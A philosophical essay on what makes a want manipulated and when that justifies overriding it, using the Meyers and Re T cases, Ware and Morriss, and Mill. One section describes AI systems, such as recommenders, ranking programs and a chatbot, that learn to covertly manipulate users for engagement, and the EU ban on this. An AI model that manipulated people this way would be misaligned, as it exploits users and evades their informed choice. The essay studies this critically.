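# What counts as manipulating someone's wants, and when that justifies overriding them

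## Wants, interests and the argument from manipulation to overriding

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) starts with a broad sense of manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something he was not at first inclined to do. Manipulation is a form of power, like force, threats and honest persuasion, and theorists disagree about what distinguishes it from them. Courts, doctors, governments and relatives sometimes decline to act on what a person says he wants because they think that somebody or something has interfered with his wants. Whether they are entitled to do so depends on what manipulation is and on what follows from finding it.

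In *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), the High Court considered the case of Douglas Meyers, a blind and diabetic man of 97 who wanted to leave his care home and live in his bungalow with his son. The son, called KF in the judgment, had driven carers away with his aggression. In September 2018 social workers found Mr Meyers at home dehydrated and unfed, sleeping on bare slats, with the boiler in pieces. The following month he told the court that he did not want KF to live with him. By November he had changed his mind, and he kept to his new view. A psychiatrist found him lucid, and the judge, Mr Justice Hayden, accepted that he had the mental capacity to decide where to live and with whom. Mr Meyers said that he had promised his late wife he would look after KF, and that he had fought in the war for freedom of choice.

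Hayden still forbade Mr Meyers to live with his son, KF. He saw no evidence that KF had forced his father into anything, but he found KF's influence "malign in its effect if not in its intention". Mr Meyers could return to his own bungalow, with carers, as long as KF did not live there.

A want, or preference, is what a person is disposed to choose or says he would choose. An interest is what is good for him, which may differ from what he wants. To override a person's want, as Hayden's order did, is to act for him against what he has said he wants, on the ground that this serves his interests.

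Overriding is one form of paternalism. X acts paternalistically towards Y, on the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's good. Paternalism is broader than overriding, because a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient who never asked about it acts without the patient's consent but does not go against anything the patient has said he wants. The usual presumption, which John Stuart Mill shared, is that whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind must justify it.

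Soft paternalists allow interference only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. They would stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge, but would let him cross if he knew its condition and still wanted to. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him anyway. An appeal to manipulation seems to be a soft paternalist argument, since it questions whether the choice is really the person's own. Mr Meyers's case doesn't fit soft paternalism well, because social workers had told him about the danger and he still wanted to accept it.

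Although going home was plainly dangerous, the case for overriding the wish to do so still needs a claim of manipulation, because of how liberals connect wants with interests. In *The Concept of Manipulation*, Ware (1981) counts as a liberal anyone who accepts that democratic government exists to promote citizens' interests, where these are "related to, but not identical with" their wants. The two cannot be identical because a person may want a result but oppose the policy that would deliver it, out of ignorance of what brings it about. Ware argues that if interests were simply wants, a conflict of interest would be only a conflict of opinions.

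But the connection cannot be too loose either, because an official who may set aside any want he thinks doesn't serve the person's good is no longer treating wants as a guide to that good. So a liberal of this sort assumes that a person's wants settle his interests unless some special fact about a particular want shows otherwise. Manipulation is a natural candidate for such a fact. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) treats independence from manipulation by others as one of the two components of self-rule, and autonomy as the barrier to unchecked paternalism. A manipulated want therefore seems less protected from being overridden.

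### The argument in three steps

Ware built an argument on this candidate, and Peter Morriss, who disputed it in 1982, reduced it to three steps. With B for the person whose want is at issue, and C for whatever condition a manipulated want has to meet, the steps are these:

1. A liberal may override B's wants, in working out B's interests, only if those wants are manipulated.
2. B's wants are manipulated only if C holds.
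3. Therefore a liberal may override B's wants only if C holds.

For Ware, C holds only if, among other conditions, an identifiable person, A, caused B's wants to change and can be held morally responsible for doing so. The argument is valid whatever C is, because it has the form O → M, M → C, so O → C, where O stands for "a liberal may override B's want" and M for "B's want is manipulated". If C fails, a liberal may not override B's want, so any dispute about C is also a dispute about whose wants a liberal must leave alone.

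What counts as manipulation is open to dispute. Noggle sorts accounts of political manipulation into those that identify it with deceptive influence, covert influence, influence with a covert intent, influence through bad reasons, and changes to the target's external situation. One can also ignore the manipulator and consider only what the target does not know or the state of his reasoning.

Whether the court could justify overriding Mr Meyers depends on which condition we use for C, even though his want is the same in each case. If C requires somebody to blame, the court would have difficulty. Hayden did not find that KF meant harm, thought that KF's behaviour pointed to mental health problems, and described father and son as so enmeshed that the autonomy of each had suffered. It is doubtful that KF was morally responsible for what his father wanted. The court would do no better if C requires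 ignorance of the facts, because Hayden agreed with a social worker that Mr Meyers had a realistic understanding of the state of the bungalow and of his son's behaviour. Hayden also wrote, however, that KF's influence kept Mr Meyers from a "truly informed decision", which is hard to reconcile with this. Damage to reasoning is a more promising condition. Hayden found that the intensity of the relationship "occludes" the father's ability to decide rationally, although the psychiatrist had found him analytical and insightful.

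Judges can also agree on C and differ over whether it holds. In *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992), a pregnant woman with pneumonia had twice said she did not want a blood transfusion, both times just after being alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness. In English law, persuasion does not invalidate a refusal, however strong it is. For the mother's influence to do so, she had to have overborne her daughter's will. The trial judge found that the mother had influenced the decision but that it was still voluntary. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson thought there was abundant evidence for the opposite finding.

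The trial judge allowed the doctors to give the patient blood despite her earlier refusal. Hospital staff had led her to think that a transfusion was unlikely and that other procedures could replace it, so he read her refusal as not covering the emergency that followed, when she could no longer speak for herself. He therefore did not have to override it, since a want can be overridden only in a situation it covers.

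### What a wider definition permits

Step 1 is the necessity premise, that others may override a want only if it is manipulated. The sufficiency premise is that others may override a want whenever it is manipulated, or M → O. Morriss's three steps include only the necessity premise, which implies that unmanipulated wants may not be overridden but never that manipulated ones may be. Widening the definition of manipulation so that more wants satisfy it therefore only lifts the prohibition from those wants.

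If C requires a blameworthy manipulator and KF was not to blame, then under the necessity premise the court may not act in Mr Meyers's case. If C instead requires damaged reasoning, the premise no longer rules out acting, but the court still needs a reason to act. Hayden's reasons were that going home to KF put Mr Meyers's life in real danger, that the state had an obligation to protect that life, and that an order directed only at living with KF restricted him no more than it had to.

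With the sufficiency premise in place, much less would do. Once the court had found the want to be manipulated, it could override it for the sake of a modest gain in comfort as readily as to save his life. (The sufficiency premise also needs a C that is enough to make a want manipulated, whereas step 2 treats C only as a requirement.)

English law works with something close to the necessity premise. Counsel for the council told the High Court that a person's vulnerability is not enough for the court to use its protective powers to override his wish; there must also be evidence that something is vitiating the wish. The precedent that Hayden relied on lists what can vitiate a wish: constraint, coercion, undue influence, and a residual class that includes deception, misinformation, illness, tiredness, pain and drugs. This makes C very wide, but the court's power to override is narrower, because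 it may make only orders that are necessary and proportionate, with proper regard for the person's autonomy.

The complaint that a broad definition of manipulation would let officials run everyone's lives depends on the sufficiency premise. A theorist who holds only the necessity premise can accept the broad definition and still require further grounds each time someone's wants are overridden. A hard paternalist rejects both premises. Whether either premise is true is a separate question from what C should be.

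### The last word and one's own commitments

Overriding someone's want is usually thought to violate their autonomy. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) argues that the term "autonomy" covers two different concerns, sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty is having the final say on matters that concern oneself, and non-alienation is living by one's own values and commitments.

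Sovereignty and non-alienation usually go together, but Enoch gives examples in which they don't. In one, his daughter won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his sovereignty, but nothing like alienation is involved, because none of his deep commitments is under threat. In another example, a devout Christian Scientist, whose faith as Enoch describes it rules out blood transfusions, loses his resolve when he is close to death and asks for one. A doctor who gives it to him lets him have the final say but goes against his deepest commitments. Enoch thinks the doctor should give it, possibly because of sovereignty.

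This distinction matters for manipulated wants because someone who overrides a want will often claim that B would have chosen differently without the manipulator. Enoch argues that such hypothetical choices can answer a concern about non-alienation but not one about sovereignty, which depends on the decision a person actually makes. He allows that correcting an apparent slip in a composer's score may respect her sovereignty as well as her commitments. If she is there insisting that it is no slip, one may still have grounds to change the score, but one cannot plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Mr Meyers, who came to court wearing his medals, insisted in the same way.

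Hayden's reasoning is stronger as an appeal to non-alienation. Mr Meyers had said that he would rather die because of KF than live without him, and Hayden could not easily reconcile this with his vigour and his ambition to reach 100. This argument has some force, but Mr Meyers's promise to his wife was also a commitment, and so was his sense of duty towards his son, which Hayden himself counted among the admirable features of his character. The order went against both. It is therefore unclear whether non-alienation supports the order, which plainly took away some of his sovereignty.

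*How nudging upsets autonomy* applies the distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation to nudging, which steers people by how options are presented without taking any away. It argues that a nudge can leave both values intact yet break the connection between them, so that a person's non-alienation no longer comes from having sovereignty. That connection would also be missing if a court read Mr Meyers's commitments correctly and its order got him to his hundredth birthday, since he would have what he hoped for, but not as a result of having made the final decision himself.

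### Foxes, grapes and teenagers

KF at least involves someone the court can identify as a manipulator. Other wants change because of a person's circumstances, without any manipulator, and any proposal for C has to deal with them. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) defines an adaptive preference as one that a person has come to hold in favour of an available option, and perhaps against unavailable ones, precisely because the one is available and the others are not. The standard example is a fox who wants some grapes, discovers that they are out of reach, and stops wanting them, perhaps after convincing himself that they are sour. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) adds the example of a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy. She would most like to compose great music, learns that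 she is nowhere near good enough, chooses philosophy, and in time comes to prefer it.

Whether these preferences are adaptive depends on which options they compare. Suppose the teenager had always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. When composing is no longer an option, she still prefers philosophy to law, and Enoch sees nothing adaptive in that. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would do so even if she could have been a great composer. Similarly, the fox's preference isn't adaptive if he leaves to find other food while still believing that the grapes are sweet. It also isn't adaptive if he gives up because he learns that reaching them would exhaust him, since he has only taken the effort into account. It is adaptive if he decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, since that is no evidence about how they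 taste.

This matters for interference because, as Pettigrew explains, we ordinarily presume that others should not interfere with a choice a person makes voluntarily and in line with his preferences, unless it is immoral. That presumption may fail if an adaptive preference has an autonomy deficit, meaning that it is not fully the person's own. Under Ware's condition, the question does not arise for the fox or the teenager. Nobody is responsible for the height of the vine or the limits of her talent, so neither want is manipulated, and the necessity premise protects both. A condition that counted every want shaped by a shortage of options as manipulated would remove that protection. Combined with the sufficiency premise, it would permit someone to push the teenager back towards composing for her own good, which is hard to believe.

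Enoch's question about what a preference is over also bears on Mr Meyers's want. His other children had broken off contact, he missed them, and Hayden thought Mr Meyers saw KF as the only family he had left. If he preferred life with KF to life with no family at all, he may simply have been choosing the best option available. Discussing women who enter polygamous marriages because their alternatives are worse, Enoch remarks that taking away someone's best available option, without changing what made it the best, adds insult to injury. Hayden's judgment shows some awareness of this, since he wanted KF out of the bungalow but also held that the council's duty included trying to bring the rest of the family back.

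## Manipulation as the act of a responsible person

Ware's account of manipulation requires somebody who is answerable for what B has come to want, which is why KF's doubtful responsibility for his father's wishes would matter to it. Noggle reports the account as four conditions for A to have manipulated B:

1. A's intervention changes B's tastes, values or way of life, the goods he chooses, his reasons for choosing them, or the weight those reasons carry with him.
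2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, to make it more likely that B will choose as A wishes.
3. B does not know about, or does not understand, the ways in which A affects his choices.
4. People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position morally responsible for all the results of structuring B's alternatives.

Suppose Mrs Hall, a widow, has always meant to stay in her own house. Her nephew, who collects her post, owns a nursing home with empty rooms. For several months he holds back letters from the council offering her help at home and from two cheaper nursing homes offering her a place. Mrs Hall comes to think that she cannot manage alone and that only her nephew's home will take her. She decides to sell the house and move in, and tells anyone who asks that this is what she wants.

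The nephew has changed both what Mrs Hall chooses and her reasons for choosing it. He did this by withholding information, which is Ware's example of structuring. Noggle infers from that example that structuring affects how B chooses among the options and leaves the options themselves alone, so it still counts as structuring even though the council and the cheaper homes would take her call. If the nephew had instead persuaded the council to withdraw its offer, he would have restricted her alternatives, which also counts. Mrs Hall meets the ignorance condition because she does not know that he keeps letters back. She knows that he collects the post and may even know that he needs to fill his rooms, but the condition concerns how A affects B, not what A is after. If she had found the letters in his car and moved in anyway, he would not have manipulated her, however badly he had behaved. He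 is also a competent adult who read the letters and hid them to fill a room, so people would blame him for the move and the sale.

### Why causing the change is not enough

In *Manipulating Manipulation* (1982), Morriss takes Ware to require that some specified person be both causally and morally responsible for the change in B's wants. A is causally responsible if what he did brought the change about, and morally responsible if he can properly be asked to answer for it. A postman who lost the same letters in a flood would be causally responsible for Mrs Hall's change of mind but might not be morally responsible.

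Ware's condition about structuring already rules out the postman as a manipulator, because it requires trying to get someone to choose something, and he was not doing that. The responsibility condition also excludes people who do try to steer someone's choice but cannot be held responsible for it, for example because they are deluded or acting under a serious threat.

Two of Ware's notes in *The Concept of Manipulation* help to explain why he wants this. In one, a parent gives in to a cunning child and says afterwards that the child "really knows how to manipulate both his parents". Ware denies that this is manipulation. The parent understood what the child was doing, and is calling it manipulation to justify something he did not want to do or should not have done. At most the child "blackmailed" him. Ware objects that the parent cannot reduce his own responsibility in this way, which makes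 sense only if being manipulated can reduce a person's responsibility. Saying that A manipulated B is therefore partly a claim about who should answer for what B did.

The other note explains how blame can transfer or spread. Suppose Mrs Hall had promised her lodger a year's notice and the sale puts him out in a week. He would ordinarily blame her, but once he hears about the letters he may blame the nephew instead, so that responsibility transfers to the nephew. If a neighbour had warned Mrs Hall that her post was going missing and she did not bother to ask about it, the lodger can reasonably blame both her and the nephew, and the responsibility has spread. Ware contrasts this with how a court assigns damages. If a court values the lodger's loss at £10,000 and charges 70% of it to the nephew, Mrs Hall owes £3,000, and any increase in his share reduces hers by the same amount. Moral blame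 is not always "zero-sum" like this, because the nephew may be more blameworthy than in a parallel case while Mrs Hall is equally blameworthy in both.

Noggle objects that people commonly count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, even when the target can see what is going on. Ware could answer that such talk is often an excuse, which seems right for the parent who simply gave in. It is less convincing for a man whose wife has made him feel guilty every day for months. He may know just what she is doing and still be less to blame for yielding. Ware himself calls the child's tactics blackmail, which can also excuse its victim. So B's ignorance, rather than a reduction in B's blame, must distinguish manipulation from other kinds of pressure, and Noggle does identify covertness as the distinguishing feature of Ware's account.

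Morriss and Noggle also report the responsibility condition differently. Morriss's version requires A to be morally responsible. Noggle's depends on what people would hold a moral agent responsible for in A's position, which leaves open whether A is a moral agent. The case of the cunning child gives some support to Noggle's wording. Ware rules out manipulation there because the parent understood, not because small children are only partly answerable for what they do, which suggests that a child who fooled his parents could have manipulated them. The two versions give the same result for Mrs Hall's nephew but may differ for KF, because people would probably blame a healthy man who drove his father's carers away, whether or not they blamed KF himself.

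### Good results and bad processes

A person can be responsible for something without being to blame for it. Suppose a smoker asks his sister to stop him wanting cigarettes by any means she likes, and not to tell him how. She bribes the shopkeeper to run out of his brand and invents a story about a friend's illness. Within a year he no longer wants to smoke. He knew she was doing something, but not what, so all four conditions seem to hold, but hardly anyone would blame her.

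Ware writes in a note on such cases that we may approve of what manipulation achieves, and may even think that the result justifies a process in which somebody does not know how others are affecting his choices. The person may want the manipulation himself. Ware says that we still do not approve of the process, because we always judge a process negatively if it stops a person from acting as a self-determining agent. "Always" is probably too strong, since the smoker could say that he was determining himself when he asked for his sister's help. But the distinction between process and result is useful, because whether a want is manipulated depends on how the person came to have it, not on whether it is good for him. The smoker's new want is manipulated, but nobody has any reason to override it. The same would be true of Mrs Hall's want if her nephew's home happened to be the best place for her.

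### The case for requiring a culprit

One advantage of the account is that it lets officials act against somebody other than B. A court that knows what the nephew did can order him to hand over the letters, and Mrs Hall can then decide again for herself. Ware cites research on American regulators' "corrective" advertising policies, which are a similar remedy. The company has to correct what it told people, who remain free to buy the product.

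Ware's account also restrains the state. An official who wants to override someone's wants must identify the manipulator, show what that person did, and show that they can be asked to answer for it. The accused can dispute all of this, whereas nobody stands accused when the claim is that advertising in general, or the class system, has distorted what people want. An official who relies on Ware's account therefore cannot use the sort of claim about institutions that Steven Lukes's theory of power would support.

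Ware's account separates manipulation cleanly from accidents with no author, like those behind the wants of the fox and the teenager.

Upbringing is a harder case. No one is responsible for many of the influences on a child either, such as the language he speaks or the decade he is born in. But suppose a father who loves cricket keeps football out of the house and never explains why, and his son grows up wanting to play cricket. The father has limited the boy's alternatives so that he would choose as the father wished, the boy doesn't understand how this happened, and the father is answerable for it. Once the boy is about six, one can no longer reply that the father hasn't changed his tastes because he had none before. Ware thanks a referee for pointing out difficulties in his original argument about children, and he relies on a notion of education that he compares to that of the philosopher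 R. S. Peters. He needs some such notion, because the four conditions do not by themselves distinguish raising a child from manipulating one.

### The same want without a culprit

Mrs Price has the same sort of house and the same savings as Mrs Hall, and she too has a nephew who owns a nursing home. He hides the same letters from her, with the same effect, but he does it because he has delusions that the council's carers mean to kill her and that she will be safe only if she chooses to live with him. He wants her to move in and sets out to make it happen, as Mrs Hall's nephew does, but he is too ill to be morally responsible for it.

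Both sales are due to go through this afternoon and would cost the women most of what they own. Friends found the letters this morning. Both women are in surgery, so nobody can show them the letters, and both left instructions for the sale to go ahead. The friends ask a judge to delay both sales.

On Morriss's version of the argument, the judge may delay Mrs Hall's sale but must let Mrs Price's go through. The women believe the same things, reasoned in the same way, would change their minds on seeing the same letters and stand to lose the same amount. The cases differ only in someone else's mental health, and it is hard to see why that should decide which woman the judge may protect.

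Mrs Hall has suffered a wrong, and a defender of Ware might say that delaying the sale helps to undo it. But the wrong gives her a claim against her nephew, whereas overriding is something the judge does to her. Neither she nor Mrs Price has done anything to deserve being treated differently, whether overriding is a burden or a protection. If it is a burden, because it takes away her final say, Mrs Hall bears it because of another person's misconduct while Mrs Price escapes it. If it is a protection, Mrs Price goes without it because her nephew is ill.

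One might argue instead that Mrs Hall's want is really her nephew's, so a judge who sets it aside is not opposing her. This argument supports requiring that some person be steering B, but not that he be answerable for it. It has some appeal, and it would explain why hidden letters seem more sinister than letters lost in a flood. But Mrs Price's nephew has also replaced her plan with his own. If the trouble is that a want expresses somebody else's purpose, his illness makes no difference.

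The remaining reason for keeping the condition is that it restrains officials. Judges who may interfere only when they can identify a culprit will perhaps interfere less often, and that may justify Mrs Price's loss. I think this is the most serious reason, but it concerns how officials behave, not whether a want is a person's own.

Ware's condition may also work badly, because a court that can protect someone only by finding a culprit has a motive to find one. Under that condition, Hayden could have protected Mr Meyers only by condemning a son whom he thought mentally unwell. The English requirement that orders be necessary and proportionate restrains judges without giving them that motive.

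A's moral responsibility seems to bear on whether anyone may blame, sue or punish him, whereas overriding is done to B. At least one later writer, the political theorist Keith Dowding, omits the condition. Noggle quotes a 2011 encyclopedia entry in which Dowding paraphrases a view like Ware's, keeping only the restricted alternatives and B's failure to understand. The 1982 replies also raise the possibility that what the two women did not know would be enough to justify overriding their wants, whoever kept it from them.

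### Influence with no author

Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and asks whose attitudes then determine whether it is manipulative. He is arguing against the view that a manipulator must think his own reasons bad, but Morriss's "specified person" faces the same difficulty. The pollster, the copywriter and the candidate may each know only part of what the advertisement does. Ware's view of blame helps a little, since blaming one of them more need not mean blaming the others less, but it does not help if none of them knew enough to be blamed.

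Software that learns from its users can easily manipulate them without its designers intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this kind of manipulation. It can arise because a language model trains on human writing, some of which is manipulative, or because training rewards a system for people's reactions, such as clicks, viewing time or approval, and manipulation is one way to get them. A recommender system, which selects what to show each user, might steer people into a long series of videos that they keep watching only because they have already spent so many hours on it.

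Suppose Mrs Hall's letters come by email, her nephew is blameless, and a program that ranks her messages puts the council's offer where she never looks. Its makers trained it to keep her reading, and nursing home brochures do that better than the council's letters. Carroll and colleagues identify four things that a definition of manipulation by such a program might refer to: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

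A program has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. A diagram of causes and effects would have a path from the program's ranking, through what Mrs Hall wants, to the time she spends reading. The incentive also depends on the period over which training counts the reward. No recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, but over many steps it may get more reward by changing the reader first and collecting the clicks later. A program may never learn the behaviour it has an incentive for, and a program with random settings might hide the letters by chance, without any incentive to do so.

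Carroll and colleagues add intent to distinguish luck of this sort from a systematic pattern. They count a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. If Mrs Hall started searching for the council's messages and the program changed its ranking in a way that kept her from them, that would look like planning. In 2023, researchers had not agreed on how to measure intent.

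Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. If he is aware of the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when he accepts it and coercion when he does not. This is close to Ware's verdict on the parent and the cunning child. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person has to know, which is a difficulty because Mrs Hall may know that a program sorts her email and have no idea what its makers trained it to do.

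Harm requires a comparison, and on one definition they review, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. But it is unclear whether "without it" means showing messages in order of arrival, using a rival company's ranking or having no email at all, and choosing any of these baselines involves a judgement about which changes in people are acceptable.

When Carroll and colleagues wrote, there was suggestive evidence that recommender systems already behaved like this. Platforms had needed to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, as one would expect if their systems had learned to promote them. But users' own tastes in what they write and share could explain much of the same pattern, and outside researchers could rarely examine the systems to find out.

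On Morriss's version of Ware's account, the email program cannot manipulate Mrs Hall, because it is not a person who can answer for anything. Noggle's wording more easily covers the program, which is in the position of a human secretary who would be answerable for the results of burying the council's letters to keep Mrs Hall reading. If intent in the sense of Carroll and colleagues can replace A's wishes, the other conditions may hold as well. But the account would then no longer identify a wrongdoer or give officials anyone to accuse, and those were the main reasons for accepting it.

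The wrongdoers could be the program's makers. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable the systems become. They also report the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware that he intends to manipulate, as long as he intends some end and is reckless about how he achieves it. A company that trains a program to hold people's attention, and never checks how it does so, fits that description fairly well. But the company has no wish about where Mrs Hall lives, so it is doubtful that it structured her alternatives to get the choice it wanted. Blaming the makers also brings back the problem of the two neighbours. Suppose one company tested its program thoroughly and another did not, and both programs buried the same letter. Whether a judge may delay a customer's sale would then depend on how carefully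 her email provider had tested its program.

### Aims and effects in European law

Legislators have had to decide whether a ban on manipulation should require intention. Article 5 of the European Union's *AI Act* bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so the distortion need not be intended. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

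*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets the word "purposefully" broadly, to include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn to do so from its training data. In one example, a provider designs a chatbot to encourage healthy living, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant no harm.

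Fault still matters. Where manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the guidelines do not treat the system as using purposefully manipulative techniques, provided that the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A careful company may therefore be treated differently from a careless one. That difference is easier to defend here than in the case of the two neighbours, because the consequence falls on the company, which can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

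The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulative techniques unchanged. It added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They follow a similar pattern to the manipulation ban, in that a company may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. How the courts will treat unintended manipulation is not yet known. About a year after the original bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

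The Commission's guidelines extend Article 5's ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist, whereas for Ware a person who understands what is happening to him is not manipulated. Unlike Ware's account, the ban also depends on harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists, among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, those that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices. Ware would presumably approve of the result but not the process, as he does in the case of the smoker's sister.

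The ban also applies only to those who supply or use the system. If Mrs Hall's email program fell under it, the authorities could fine the provider and take the program off the market, but Article 5 would not entitle anyone to stop her from selling her house.

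## Ignorance of the facts as the ground for overriding

A judge who wanted to delay both nursing-home sales could cite what Mrs Hall and Mrs Price do not know about the other care on offer, without mentioning the nephews. If their ignorance is enough to justify a delay, it makes no difference whether a greedy nephew, a deluded nephew or a flood kept the letters from them.

Mill held a view of this kind more than a century before Ware. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines a person about to cross a bridge found to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official or anyone else may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". Mill does not ask why the man is unaware of the danger, which could be because a thief took the warning sign or because he is new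 to the district.

The permission is narrow. It lapses if there is time for a warning, and it covers only certain harm. If the bridge might hold, Mill thinks that nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. (Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect.)

Mill deals separately with people who make money by encouraging what the state thinks is bad for others, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He sees considerable force in the argument that the state may shield people from such self-interested advice, though he does not decide whether this justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. Even then, people could gamble at home. So for Mill, an instigator's self-interest is at most a reason to restrict the instigator, whereas the ignorance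 of the man at the bridge is a reason to stop the man himself.

*Mill on Liberty* (Ten 1980) says that the ignorance of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge "justifies a temporary restriction of his freedom". On Ten's reading, Mill allows this only when the decision is defective and its consequences are bad. Both conditions are required, so nobody may grab a tourist who takes the wrong bridge out of ignorance if that bridge is sound.

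### The exchange of 1982

In *Manipulating Manipulation*, Morriss accused Ware of two errors. One can reasonably match them to the two premises of Ware's argument, the necessity premise and the requirement of a responsible manipulator, but Morriss may have divided them differently.

Ware answered in *Manipulation, Liberalism and Paternalism* (1982). He took the second error first so that he could discuss the other "in the context of anti-paternalist liberal arguments", and he cited the pages of *On Liberty* that contain Mill's bridge example. His defence was probably that liberals start with a strong presumption against interfering with people for their own good, and that overriding wants only when they have been manipulated keeps the exceptions few.

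Ware says in a note that a liberal would "also require intervention" if someone had been forced into wanting to drink sulphuric acid. That is hard to reconcile with the necessity premise. A person who understands how someone else is affecting his choices is not manipulated in Ware's sense, and a person beaten until he wants to drink acid usually does understand this. If a liberal may override his want, manipulation is not necessary for overriding. Ware could amend the premise so that a liberal may override a want only if it results from manipulation or force. But then he would need a reason not to add other grounds, and ignorance is an obvious candidate.

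*Abandoning Manipulation* (Morriss, 1982) responded that Ware had conceded much of the case against him "without apparently realizing it". The remark about force may be one of the concessions Morriss meant. The appeal to Mill is probably another, because Morriss quotes from the same pages of *On Liberty* and refers to the page where Ten says that ignorance is what permits interference. If Mill is a model anti-paternalist, an anti-paternalist can interfere without first identifying a manipulator.

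### Punch and acid

In a note to *Abandoning Manipulation*, Morriss imagines telling a man that he is drinking sulphuric acid. The man denies it. Both agree that the man wants an alcoholic punch and does not want an acidic one. If Morriss stops him, his only ground is his own "claimed superior knowledge".

The man and whoever stops him disagree about what is in the glass, not about what he should want. If he knew about the acid and wanted to drink it anyway, whoever stopped him would have to maintain that the want itself was bad for him. How the acid got into the bowl doesn't matter. Suppose a cleaner left an unlabelled bottle beside the gin and the host poured it in. Nobody tried to change what the man wants, but hardly anyone would let him drink.

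This is a counterexample to Ware's conclusion that a liberal may override a want only if some responsible person caused it to change. Ware's argument is valid, so at least one of its premises must be false. One could keep the necessity premise and redefine manipulation so that C is simply ignorance of what one is choosing. The man's want for the glass would then count as manipulated even though nobody had manipulated him. Alternatively, one could keep Ware's definition and give up the necessity premise. Morriss's title suggests that he preferred to stop relying on manipulation.

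An example in *Persuasion as a Political Concept* (Burnell and Reeve, 1984) supports giving up the premise. A smoker's friend tells him about a surgeon's lecture on the dangers of cigarettes. The friend may exaggerate the figures on purpose, misremember them, or report them accurately to a smoker who mishears. In each case the smoker quits, but would not have if he had known the true figures. Burnell and Reeve count only the deliberate exaggeration as manipulation, because it is the only case in which the friend lacks good faith. If ignorance were the test, an honest slip of memory would also be manipulation, which would stretch the word a long way. Ignorance is also not sufficient for overriding, since nobody would put this man, or the smoker whose sister tricked him, back on cigarettes.

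One might instead deny, as Mill's wording suggests, that stopping the drinker overrides any want, since he wants punch and the glass does not contain punch. This saves the necessity premise but makes it much less useful, because an official who thought he knew better could always claim to be serving the person's real want. It also ignores that the man says he wants this glass as well as punch. Whoever takes the glass from him may well be right to do so, but still overrides one want to satisfy the other.

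### How much a person has to know

Nobody knows everything about what they choose, so an ignorance condition needs a threshold. Philosophers and economists have faced a similar problem about welfare. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the theory that people are well off to the extent that they satisfy their informed preferences, meaning those they can form from accurate information and considered judgement.

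If welfare consisted in satisfying actual preferences, drinking the acid would be good for the man unless his other preferences, such as staying alive, were also counted. Some theorists appeal instead to ideal preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Mrs Hall's welfare would then depend on the preferences of someone who knew every care home in the country and could compare them all at once. One critic Fumagalli quotes finds it hard to see how the motives of such a different person could be relevant to her good, and Fumagalli calls the ideal version untenable.

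Informed preferences require less. Fumagalli treats information as a matter of degree, and allows that how much a person needs may depend on the person and the choice. That is sensible, since selling a house takes more knowledge than buying a sandwich. But it works less well as a rule for officials, because people could not tell in advance which of their choices it protected, and an official who wanted to interfere could raise the amount of information required.

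It is also unclear whether it matters that a person's ignorance is his own fault. Ware's responsibility condition, which Burnell and Reeve set out in full, exempts A if B was negligent, so a man who walked past a warning sign without reading it would not count as manipulated, even if someone had lured him to the bridge. An ignorance condition would still let a passer-by seize him, which seems better because carelessness is a poor reason to let someone drown.

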